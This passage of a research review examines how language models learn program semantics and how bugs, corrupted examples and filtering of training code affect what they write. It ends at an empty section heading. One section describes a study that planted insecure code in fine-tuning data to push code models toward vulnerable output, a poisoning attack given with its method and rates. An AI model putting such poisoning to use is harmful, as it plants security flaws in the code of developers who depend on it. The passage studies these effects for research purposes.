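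Neither altered version is a perfect control. Swapping left and right mirrors the robot's real path unless an obstacle gets in the way, so a probe could read the real state and reflect it. The gap could therefore be small even if the model does represent the real state. With the full reassignment, a gap could appear even if the model does not represent the real state. The two marker operations do not affect the features the probes predict, but after the reassignment they turn the robot. An altered run therefore has more turns to keep track of, which might make a probe working from the text alone do worse on it.

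Jin and Rinard's data contain a partial answer to this second problem. Both gaps were about zero in the middle phase of training, when the model already wrote varied programs but few correct ones, and they grew as it began to write more correct ones. If the altered rules were simply harder to follow, a gap should have appeared earlier, although the probes could extract less information of any kind from the activations at that stage. When the output grids were hidden, the left-right gap for the state one operation back shrank to between 0.1 and 0.7 points, while the gap for the full reassignment remained between 4.8 and 15.1 points.

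Together, these results make it likely that the model represented some of the robot's state. The most persuasive evidence is the drop for the linear probe, which has the least capacity to run programs itself. The results also suggest that the activations kept much of the program's text.

### What the grids supply

Jin and Rinard's model was trained on a corpus that shows what programs do, which the Java thought experiment rules out. The ten grids before each program take up at least 640 tokens, while the program has at most 10 operations. Ordinary repositories have roughly the reverse, with a lot of code and few records of what it did. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn semantics from text that includes inputs and outputs, but it has little bearing on bare code. It does answer one of Bender and Koller's points, since nobody equipped this model to recognise that the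 grids were test cases.

The language is also much simpler than real ones. It has no loops or branches, so each operation runs exactly once and the model never has to work out which comes next. Years earlier, *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) had trained models on a fuller version of Karel with `for` loops, `while` loops and conditionals. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019) tested earlier Karel models on programs and grids sampled more evenly, and accuracy was much lower than on the original test set. Jin and Rinard drew their test grids the same way as their training grids, so their 92.4% might fall in a similar test.

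Their experiment does not show whether the model used the states that the probes found. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard said the results are consistent with the model reasoning from those states, but the experiments were not designed to show that it does. A researcher would have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes accordingly.

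### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, made that kind of change. Variable binding is the link between a variable's name and its value. Their programs have 16 lines that each set a variable to a digit or to another variable, followed by a line that asks for one variable's value. This is a shortened example in the same format:

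```
p = 7
d = p
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `w`. Line 6 sets `w` to `j`, line 4 sets `j` to `k`, and line 3 sets `k` to 2, so the answer is 2, after three steps. The variables `p`, `d` and `b` are distractors, and `b` is especially effective because it branches off the same chain. Chains in the actual programs have one to four steps. The sampling procedure also includes long distractor chains, so a model cannot succeed by picking the value at the root of the longest chain.

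Wu and colleagues trained a Transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 such programs, each followed by its answer. The objective was again plain next-token prediction. About half the tokens are random letters and digits that no model could predict with certainty, and nearly all the rest are fixed symbols. Only the final digit, about 1 token in 68, depends on following a chain. That was enough for the model to learn the skill, but the share of such tokens in ordinary code is probably far lower.

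The model again learned in phases. For the first 800 steps of training it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program, but in the example above it would give 7, which is wrong. A second jump began around step 14,000 and brought accuracy to 99%. Final accuracy was above 99.9% on programs held out of training. Five more runs with different random starting values went through the same phases.

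Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find the mechanism. Suppose the model runs on the example above and, separately, on a copy in which line 3 reads `k = 5`. The right answers are 2 and 5. The researcher repeats the first run but replaces the activations at one token and one layer with those from the second run. If the model's answer changes from 2 to 5, those activations carried the value and the model used it. A probe can show only that the information is present, not that it affects the answer.

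They could follow the value through the network by repeating this for every layer and token. In the example, the 2 would first pass from line 3 to the `k` at the end of line 4, then to the `j` at the end of line 6, then to the `w` in the question, and finally to the colon, where the model gives its answer. Attention heads, the Transformer components that copy information from one token to another, move the value. Wu and colleagues identified the main heads by replacing the output of one head at a time. One head in layer 8 took part in the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests that the model reuses parts of one procedure instead of learning a separate one for each chain length.

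They also found that the activations store digits and variable names in separate sets of directions. Swapping just the 10 directions for digits changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping the 26 directions for names did so in 87%.

The longest chains in training had four steps, but the procedure remained accurate on chains of up to 13, as long as the answer was not near the top of the program. When the answer is on the first line, the model still uses the old shortcut, which copies the digit to the final colon early in the network. The general procedure overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The shortcut depends on the length of the training programs. On programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on line 1.

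This illustrates a point Guerzhoy made with Copernicus. Training rewarded correct predictions, and the shortcut produced them on line 1, so nothing in training pushed the model to drop it. A model that has learned a general method for following code may therefore still fail on easy programs where a shortcut gives the answer before that method does.

Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the values of all 26 variables at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes gave the right value for only 31% of the variables that had one, and the complete state in 9% of cases. As *Excess Separability* points out, low probe accuracy is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it could be elsewhere or in a form that linear probes cannot read. In this model, at least some of it was at the variable names within the lines. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only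 the bindings it needs instead of keeping a full record of the program's state. A model can therefore give nearly perfect answers about a program without holding a complete table of its variables in any one place.

### Variables that change

In the chain task, a variable's value stays the same once it is set, so the model only has to look it up. In real code, values keep changing, as `total` does in `sum_to`. A common way to test whether a model can track such changes is to shuffle a few items repeatedly and ask for their order.

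Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied Transformers trained or fine-tuned on this task and found that they learn one of two methods. The first repeatedly combines neighbouring shuffles until a single shuffle remains. This is faster than going through them one at a time and suits a Transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. The second starts by working out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then uses the first method to choose among the rest.

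A corpus of code rarely states the order after every shuffle. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, therefore wrote the task as Python sessions with occasional `print` statements, along these lines:

```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
print(b)
3
```

After the first swap, `a` is 2 and `b` is 1, and the second swap gives `b` the value 3 and `c` the value 1. A model has to follow both swaps to predict the printed 3. Siems and colleagues used five variables, sessions of up to 64 commands, and a partial printout after every one, two, four or eight commands.

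Siems and colleagues trained three networks of 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 sessions. The Transformer did not learn to track the variables, but a variant of DeltaNet did, and it remained accurate on sessions longer than any in training. DeltaNet is a recurrent network, so it carries a fixed-size memory forward and updates it at each token. The successful variant can reverse the sign of part of that memory, and a swap of two items is mathematically such a reversal. The version without this ability failed. A single head in the successful network tracked the variables. Restricting that head made accuracy collapse, while restricting any other made no difference.

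They also fine-tuned a small pretrained Transformer, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on similar sessions. It learned simple swaps when a printout followed every command, but accuracy fell quickly as printouts became rarer. This seems at odds with Li and colleagues' finding that Transformers can learn to track shuffles. The amount of feedback during training may explain the difference, since a Transformer that can represent the method may still fail to learn it when the training text rarely shows the state. Printed values are probably rarer in most public code than in any of these sessions, though large models train on far more data.

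The text of real code also doesn't always show what happens when it runs. If a program swaps `a` and `b` only when a random number is below 0.5, a model can at best assign each order a probability of one half until a later `print(a)` shows which one resulted. Siems and colleagues prove that the natural way for a linear recurrent network like DeltaNet to store such probabilities can fail on certain sequences, so a network that succeeds at the deterministic task may not succeed at this one.

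### Loops, branches and written-out traces

Jin told MIT News that a more general setting would come next, but no follow-up seems to have extended the Karel experiment to loops, branches or incorrect programs. Other small-model studies include loops or branches, but their training text contains complete execution traces, and the model writes out each state instead of having to keep it in its activations.

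Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, trained Transformers of about 154 million parameters on random Python functions with `if` and `while` blocks. Arithmetic was limited to adding or subtracting 1, so each step was trivial. A trace counted as correct only if every step was right. A standard design with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent each token's position, got 98.0% of traces right on short programs like those it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 40.8% on programs of 41 to 60 lines, compared with a maximum of 40 in training, and to 3.9% on traces of 172 to 300 steps, compared with a maximum of 103 in training.

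The low score does not mean that the model failed to learn the rules, because if errors were independent, a model that got 98.6% of steps right would complete a 236-step trace only about 4% of the time. The network's design also mattered a great deal. Another way of encoding positions raised accuracy on the longest traces to 93.5%, but none of the ten designs reached 65% on the longer programs.

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much further with a smaller model of 59.5 million parameters. They designed MicroPy, a small language that can in principle express any computation. It has conditionals, recursion (functions that call themselves) and data that programs can change. Each step of a MicroPy trace either looks something up, such as a variable's value, or replaces an expression with a simpler one. There are only a few kinds of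 step, so training can cover all of them. When part of the computation finishes, the software around the model deletes the intermediate steps and keeps the result, so the text doesn't grow with every step.

Xu and colleagues trained the model on traces of random programs, then tested it on programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. It predicted every token correctly on traces up to 60 times longer than those in training. Next-token training can therefore teach a Transformer to execute loops and branches almost perfectly if the text shows every step and the model only has to carry out one at a time. A model that reads ordinary source files isn't shown the steps and has to carry out several at once.

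### Why random programs have no bugs

The random programs in these studies have no intended behaviour, so they cannot contain bugs. Xu and colleagues' model learned to execute useful programs by training on programs that do nothing useful. This supports the idea that a model can learn program semantics from a corpus without correct programs, as long as the corpus accurately records what its programs do.

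Every program in Jin and Rinard's corpus is correct in the narrow sense that it produces the output grids printed before it. Incorrect programs could be added in two ways. A program could be paired with grids that it does not produce. The text would then contain a false record of what the program's operations do, like the assertion `sum_to(4) == 10` beside the faulty loop, and this could damage what the model learns about the language. Alternatively, the grids could stay accurate while a comment above the program states a different goal. This is much closer to an ordinary bug, and it should mostly affect which program the model writes when someone asks for that goal.

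## Why scattered errors can cancel out and shared errors do not

Ordinary bugs affect the code a model writes, but the size of the effect depends less on how many bugs there are than on whether programmers make the same mistakes. When mistakes differ from one programmer to the next, they are spread across many incorrect versions of the code, and each version may be rare enough that the model still writes the correct one.

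### How a low temperature acts as a vote

Suppose that 80% of the training programs make some choice correctly and that four different bugs each appear in 5% of them. A model with the lowest possible loss assigns exactly these probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it is right 80% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Squaring gives 0.64 for the correct choice and 0.0025 for each bug, so the model is right with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 4 × 0.0025), or about 98.5%. If the model always takes the most likely option, it makes this choice correctly every time.

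The difference is larger for whole programs. Over ten independent choices like this one, the chance of getting them all right is about 11% at a temperature of 1, 86% at 0.5, and 100% if the model always picks the likeliest option. The model could therefore write a bug-free program every time, even though only about one in nine programs in this corpus would be free of bugs.

Now suppose that only 40% of the programs are correct. The other 60% could contain many different bugs or one shared bug:

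| Training programs | Right at temperature 1 | Right at 0.5 | Right with the likeliest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct, four bugs at 5% each | 80% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 40% correct, twelve bugs at 5% each | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| 40% correct, one bug at 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The last two rows have the same share of faulty code, but lowering the temperature fixes the problem in one and makes it worse in the other, because it amplifies the most common option whether or not that option is correct. For this to help, correct code has to be more common than the most common bug, but it doesn't have to outnumber all the bugs combined.

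A model can also reproduce a minority error when programmers write the correct code in several ways. Suppose that 30% of the functions called `sum_to` use `range(1, n + 1)`, and 30% use `range(n + 1)`, which gives the same total because it only adds a 0. The other 40% use the buggy `range(1, n)`. A model that always takes the most likely token writes `1` after `range(`, since 70% of the functions do. Of those functions, 57% (40 out of 70) close the bracket after `range(1, n`, so the model writes the bug every time, although 60% of all the functions are correct.

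### Models that outperform their sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model can do better than everyone who produced its training data. It treats the data as a mixture of several experts' answers. If all the experts answer the same range of questions equally often, a model that copies the mixture at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the experts, which can score higher than any one of them.

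Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens with a single expert who makes random slips, and also with several experts who each know one area and guess elsewhere. For example, three programmers might each know a different one of three libraries and pick at random from ten options when they use the other two. Each is right 40% of the time. In the mixture of their answers to any question, the correct option has a probability of 40% and each of the nine wrong options has about 7%, so a model that takes the most likely option is right every time.

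Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training Transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games written as lists of moves. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They gave the models neither the rules nor a view of the board, then rated them by having them play against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not exceed the 1500 limit of its training data.

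Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less diverse, and they found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated group. But three models are weak evidence for this, and a network of this size that plays without seeing the board may be unable to play much above a 1500 rating.

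Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They created a fictional world of people and places, then simulated authors who wrote paragraphs about it. Each author knew a random 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers of the right type for the rest, such as the wrong country. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from 100 such authors. The model's most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time, while its accuracy when sampled at a temperature of 1 stayed close to the authors' own.

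The number of authors matters because a vote can't recover a fact that nobody knows. With five authors, the chance that none of them knows a given fact is 0.8^5, or 33%. With 100, about 20 give the right answer, and the 80 wrong answers are spread over many alternatives.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can fail. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In another experiment, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, and with enough writers the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. A similar tendency could help models learn specialised programming libraries, which experts probably use more than beginners do. It would help less with loop bounds, because programmers at every level write loops.

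### Learning a rule from corrupted arithmetic

A vote needs many answers to the same question, and many functions in a corpus occur only once. But a network can also correct errors by learning a rule from many different questions. *To Grok or not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) studied this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. For example, 60 + 50 gives 13 when the modulus is 97.

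In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on half of the possible sums and replaced 35% of the answers with random numbers. No sum occurred twice, so there were no correct copies of a sum to offset a wrong answer. The network learned to reproduce nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly 100% of the unseen sums right.

The network did this with two groups of neurons. In one group, the weights rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number increases, which suits arithmetic that wraps around. In the other, the weights are irregular. Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron with the inverse participation ratio, which is 1 for a single pure wave and falls towards 1/97 as the weights become less regular. When they removed the least regular neurons first, the network reproduced fewer of the memorised errors and its accuracy on unseen sums stayed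 high. When they removed the most regular neurons first, the network kept the memorised errors and lost the rule.

Weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights during training, nearly eliminated the memorising neurons. The network first fitted all the training answers, including the corrupted ones. Its training accuracy then dropped to about 65%, because it began giving the correct answers to sums whose training answers were corrupted. However, with too many wrong answers or too few examples, the network memorised everything and did no better than chance on new sums. Very strong weight decay destroyed what it had learned.

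Random errors follow no rule that could compete with addition. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with rule-based ones by training language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another every error in a given type of problem came from the same false rule.

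Krestnikov added up the probability that a model gave to the correct answer and to every wrong answer the error generator could produce, then measured the correct answer's share of that total. A model that only copied the frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rules, the latter being close to no preference. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer in either corpus.

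An easier test would have exaggerated the effect. Comparing the correct answer only with the one wrong answer in the corpus gives 77.6% at the same size, because it ignores the probability the model assigns to the other wrong answers. Krestnikov has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version that relied on such comparisons, including the claim that models reject false rules more strongly when the rules take more information to describe.

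A nine-point gain over copying the frequencies is modest, but choosing the most likely token adds the benefit of the vote. With that method, the model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for the one trained on false rules. When solutions using false rules outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model ranked the false answer higher in 72% of pairs. That share rose to 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20.

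Errors can cause trouble even when they don't follow one simple rule. In another test, a digit in the problem determined which of several wrong answers appeared in the corpus. Across models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was about 44%, compared with about 55% when the errors were random. Krestnikov can't tell whether these models had moved towards the false answers or just become less sure of the correct ones. In one exception, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation lost some probability to the correct answers.

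A programmer who believes that `range` includes its upper limit is applying a consistent but false rule and will repeat the mistake in many functions. Correct functions elsewhere in the corpus don't show that this is an error unless they outnumber the faulty ones or the corpus also records what the code returns.

### Sorting reliable sources from unreliable ones

A model could improve on a simple vote by giving more weight to reliable authors. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether ordinary training leads a model to do this. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and wrote definitions that linked each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the questions and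 answers elsewhere in the training data, and those with the second never did.

They then fine-tuned the same 2.8-billion-parameter model on new definitions without any questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition carried the reliable label. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the model must have learned in the first stage to absorb more from one source than the other. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. The result is somewhat messy, though, because when they asked directly whom an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new label worked even better than those with the reliable one.

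Source labels also help when most of the data are useless. In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on models trained on artificial data, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about people who hardly ever appeared twice. With the useful biographies repeated the same number of times, the model could store up to 20 times less knowledge from them than it could without the added text. When every useful biography began with a special token, the amount fell only by about half. A website's address could serve as this label in web text, and a repository's name might in code.

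Large models may cope with useless text without such labels. In experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large, long-trained models did better on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions. Some even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order. But Mohri and colleagues distinguish junk from text that gives wrong answers. They expect a model trained on many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen to learn that error. A buggy function is the second kind of text, because it looks like good code but continues in the wrong way.

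A model's ability to sort sources can also work against the user. Suppose a certain choice is correct in 95% of careful-looking files and 30% of careless-looking ones, and the rest all share the same bug. If 77% of files look careful, the choice is correct in 80% of the corpus. A model that can tell the two kinds apart will still write the bug when it continues a careless-looking file, even at a low temperature, because 70% of such files contain it.

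### Wrong steps followed by corrections

Errors can be useful if the text shows that they are errors. In another part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems. Each step of a solution computes one quantity, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. Ye and colleagues inserted such mistakes at random and followed each with a special marker meaning "go back" and then a correct step.

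They compared this with training on error-free solutions and kept the total number of tokens equal, so the data with mistakes covered fewer problems. Training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free data to about 94% when each step had a 50% chance of starting with a mistake. Excluding the wrong steps from the loss, so that the model would not learn to imitate them, was unnecessary.

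Training on so many mistakes did not teach the model to make them. A model trained with a 20% error rate used the marker fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. One reason is that the mistakes were scattered. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. If half the data is wrong at that step, each correct continuation has a probability of 25% and each wrong one has about 6%, so the most likely continuation is still correct. The other reason is that the marker identifies every mistake as soon as it occurs.

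The experiment also tested error detection separately from correction. A model that had seen only correct solutions could detect its mistakes with 99% accuracy after a small amount of extra training. But when it was allowed to go back and try again after each detected mistake, its accuracy on the hardest problems rose by only about 2 points. Ye and colleagues also tried to teach such a model to correct itself with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, but this worked much less well than including the corrections in pretraining. Full fine-tuning worked, but took about as much compute as another pretraining run.

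In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to code. They had a language model explain, step by step, how to build each of about 9,000 database queries. They then inserted steps from elsewhere in the same explanation as mistakes, again followed by a marker and the correct step. After continued pretraining on these examples, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote up to 4 percentage points more queries that returned the right result than it did after training on the error-free version. LoRA again failed. The gain was much smaller than in the mathematics experiment, and the mistakes were planted only in the explanations, not in the queries.

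Later results on large models are mixed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) attributes part of reasoning models' ability to correct themselves to training on errors and corrections. But it found that adding the word "Wait" raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a model without that training, from 57% to 90%, almost level with its reasoning counterpart. DeepSeek-V3 could evidently correct many errors already but needed a cue. In a small pilot for *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters became better at predicting verified corrections but did not reliably recover from errors more often. They had little room to improve, since they started at 86% to 92% accuracy.

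Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) put the mistake in the model's own partial answer. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, they gave a model mathematics problems with a flawed first step and used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. They adapted the idea from RECAP, a method for making models recover from bad reasoning in safety tests. The resulting model solved 24% of problems that began with a flawed step, compared with 19% for a model that had practised only on clean problems. Both solved 41% of clean problems. The 5-point difference could easily be chance, because its standard error with 100 test problems is nearly 6 points.

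Mistakes without corrections do more damage, but sometimes surprisingly little. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used the same kind of mathematics problems as Ye and colleagues, kept the final answers correct and corrupted the working that leads to them. These are the results for problems with 23 operations:

| Working in the training data | Correct answers |
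|---|---|
| valid | 58.0% |
| one tenth scrambled | 60.1% |
| three tenths scrambled | 27.8% |
| taken from a different problem | 17.4% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the last model had learned almost nothing that helped with hard problems. It still answered 82% of problems correctly when they were no longer than those in training, mainly because it did well on the short ones. Testing it only on familiar, easy problems would have hidden much of the damage.

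*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on a stronger model's reasoning can improve results in mathematics and code even when every example ends in a wrong answer, and that this sometimes works better than training on human-written solutions. One proposed reason is that most of the steps are still valid. Many buggy programs are also mostly correct. In the faulty `sum_to`, only one expression is wrong, and the rest correctly shows how to add up numbers in a loop.

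### How programmers' bugs differ

Every sum in these experiments has one right answer, and most of the planted errors were random. Bugs in real programs, however, often have shared causes. The off-by-one error in `sum_to`, for example, is easy to make for anyone used to counting from 1 to n. People can also copy a faulty answer from a popular forum into hundreds of projects, and each copy counts as a separate vote even though one person made the mistake. Removing duplicate files reduces this problem, but it doesn't help when many people make the same mistake independently.

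Real bugs also rarely come with labels. Ye and colleagues' marker followed every mistake immediately, whereas a faulty function in a repository looks like any other code. Its fix may be in a later version of the file, which is no help to a model trained only on the old one. Commits that fix bugs are the closest equivalent to the marker, but they cover only the bugs that somebody found. For the rest, correct code has to outnumber faulty code, and surveys of how often models repeat historical bugs give some idea of how often it doesn't. Experiments that add faulty code to real training sets test the effect of that code more directly.

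Many functions have no single correct version for a majority vote to find, because the same loop can be right for one author's purpose and wrong for another's. A model that averages over such functions learns which loop is more common, but the next user may want the less common one.

Faulty code still follows the rules of Python, so bugs don't obscure those rules, however many programmers share them. False records of what code does are a greater threat, and they don't scatter like random errors either. People usually write a failing test by stating the result they wanted, so tests for different buggy versions of `sum_to` would tend to contain the same false assertion, `sum_to(4) == 10`.

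## Experiments that add or remove faulty code in real training sets

Researchers know which examples are wrong when they plant errors in artificial data, but nobody has a list of the faults in public code. An experiment on real faults therefore needs a way to detect them, and its results apply only to the faults it can detect. The usual choice is a static analyser, which searches source code for known bad patterns without running it. Tests can also catch wrong logic, but many public functions have none.

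### Removing what a scanner flags

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on public code and another on the same code with flagged functions removed. They took Python functions from The Stack, a public archive of open-source code, and kept only those with a docstring, because each training example gave the model a description and asked for the function. They also removed comments and excluded tests, which left 4.4 million functions for training.

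The static analyser Semgrep flagged 219,723 of these functions, or 4.98%. Another 37,253 (0.84%) contained syntax errors. Improta and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining behind it, once with these two groups and once without. Each version then wrote the same 551,641 functions, and Semgrep checked the output. They also tested both on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests:

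| Result | Full training set | Cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|
| functions flagged by Semgrep | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51% | 50% |

In one example, the described function computes a hash (a short code derived from some data) of a vehicle's listing number. Both models wrote functions that match the description, but the first used MD5, an old method that Semgrep flags as insecure, and the second used SHA-256.

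The HumanEval scores imply that the flagged functions did little to help or harm the model's ability to write working code. Removing them caused no measurable loss. Fine-tuning on the cleaned set mostly changed which of several working solutions the model preferred. However, one point on HumanEval is only one or two problems, so the test could easily miss an effect of a few points.

The result also provides little evidence about wrong logic. Of Semgrep's 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 37 concern correctness, such as a rule against changing a list while looping over it. Such a scanner cannot reliably catch the faulty `sum_to`, because `range(1, n)` is correct in many other functions. Yet functional errors and stability failures are the bugs that researchers report most often in AI-generated code, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025),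 a review of 126 studies.

The experiment also used Semgrep to select the functions to remove and to grade the output, so it measured improvement on the same patterns that the cleaning targeted. Improta and colleagues checked 400 flagged issues by hand and judged 97.75% of them genuine, which suggests that false alarms were rare but doesn't show how many bugs Semgrep missed.

Even among the issues that Semgrep can find, the improvement was uneven. Improta and colleagues give the total number of issues in each model's output and the share in each category, which together imply these approximate counts:

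| Category | Full training set | Cleaned training set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

Correctness issues fell the least. Perhaps a model copies habits from its examples, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding, but makes many of its logic errors by itself. The categories overlap, however, because Semgrep classifies missing parentheses as a maintainability issue, although they can be a real logic error. If `is_open` is a method, `if door.is_open:` is always true, even when the door is closed. Improta and colleagues report that the model trained on the full set made this kind of mistake more often than the programmers it had learned from, so it was not simply reproducing errors at the rate they occurred in its training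 data.

Both versions also had the same pretraining, probably on code with similar flaws. Before any fine-tuning, Semgrep flagged 7.09% of the model's functions. Fine-tuning on the cleaned data therefore overrode much of the model's existing tendency to write such code, and some of the remaining 2.16% may come from pretraining.

Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a smaller version of the experiment in *Taught by the Flawed*. They used another scanner, Bandit, which flagged about 6% of 113,811 Python functions, and trained one model with the flagged functions and one without. They compared the models on only five prompts, and most of the answers were unusable. In the one informative case, a database lookup, the model trained on the cleaned set inserted the username into the query more safely, which Xia and Alalfi call weak evidence.

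### Raising the share of vulnerable code

If vulnerable examples cause vulnerable output, adding more of them should make the output worse. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, a study of deliberate attacks on training data. They replaced safe code with insecure code that did the same job and left the descriptions unchanged. They varied the number of replacements from 5 to 40 in steps of five, or 0.7% to 5.8% of a small fine-tuning set, and repeated this for three groups of weaknesses and three models, making 72 runs in total.

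Without the replacements, none of the models wrote vulnerable code in the test. For the two pretrained models, every five additional examples raised the vulnerable share of the output by about 5.3 percentage points on average. In the worst case, that share reached about 81% with less than 6% of the training data altered. A third model, trained from scratch, produced vulnerable code less often and less predictably.

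These numbers differ greatly from those of Improta and colleagues, where 4.98% of the training code and 5.85% of the model's output were flagged, probably because the attack concentrated its examples. Cotroneo and colleagues altered the answers to particular kinds of request and then tested similar requests, so the insecure version could be common among the relevant examples but rare in the whole set. This fits the averaging argument, in which the model's choice depends on how often programmers make that choice in similar code. The bug rate of a whole corpus is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will write a particular bug.

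Cotroneo and colleagues also found no significant change in the correctness of the pretrained models' code. But they measured correctness by how closely the text of each answer matched a reference solution, which doesn't show whether the code works.

Accidental vulnerabilities may have weaker effects than planted ones. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on vulnerable public code did not significantly increase some dangerous weaknesses, including those that let an attacker insert commands into a database query.

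### Filtering and rewriting a pretraining corpus

Comparing datasets during pretraining tests more directly what models learn from raw source files, but it takes far more compute. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) limited the compute by continuing the pretraining of an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B, for about 50 billion tokens per run. They changed only the Python code, which made up 16% of the mixture. Every run used the same number of tokens, so filtering changed the content of the training data but not the amount.

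They first removed files that Python could not parse, then files that scored below 7 out of 10 with pylint, a tool that checks code against style rules and common errors. After that, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rewrote the remaining code in two passes:

| Change to the Python data | Gain on HumanEval |
|---|---|
| removing 9.7% of files for syntax errors, then 34.3% of the rest for low pylint scores | 1 to 2 points in total |
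| rewriting for style: clearer names, docstrings, type labels, error handling | 7 to 9 points |
| rewriting to add missing dependencies and use faster algorithms | 5 to 6 points |

Filtering therefore helped only a little, even though it discarded about two fifths of the files. Dropping the code that the larger model scored low added less than a point. The finished dataset beat Stack-Edu, a public corpus filtered for educational quality, by 17.0 points on HumanEval. In a shorter experiment with another model, Qwen2-7B, the lead over Stack-Edu was 10.3 points.

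The experiment does not show that removing bugs caused these gains. The rewriting also changed names, documentation, structure and algorithms, and nobody ran the second pass without the first. The rewritten code also reflects the larger model's knowledge of programming. Fujii and colleagues attribute the improvement to data quality, and point out that their corpus contains only code, with no instructions or answers that could teach a model to follow requests. But code alone can still transfer knowledge from a model with nearly nine times as many parameters.

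Like machine-written summaries, rewriting requires guesses about intent: a model could correct the loop in `sum_to` or document it as it stands. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may reflect the rewriting model's preferences. One of those preferences, for conventional function names, lowered scores on another benchmark, MBPP, by about 10 points. Models trained on the restyled code used conventional names, but the benchmark's tests called the functions by their original, unconventional ones, so a function could fail even if its code was correct.

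The benefit of a filter can also depend on the amount of training. In a study described by He and colleagues, removing long files improved results on short tasks when compute was limited, but the advantage disappeared with more training. Mohri and colleagues found a similar pattern for web text. Fujii and colleagues did not test training runs longer than 50 billion tokens, so their gains may not carry over to a full pretraining run.

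### Removing solutions that fail their tests

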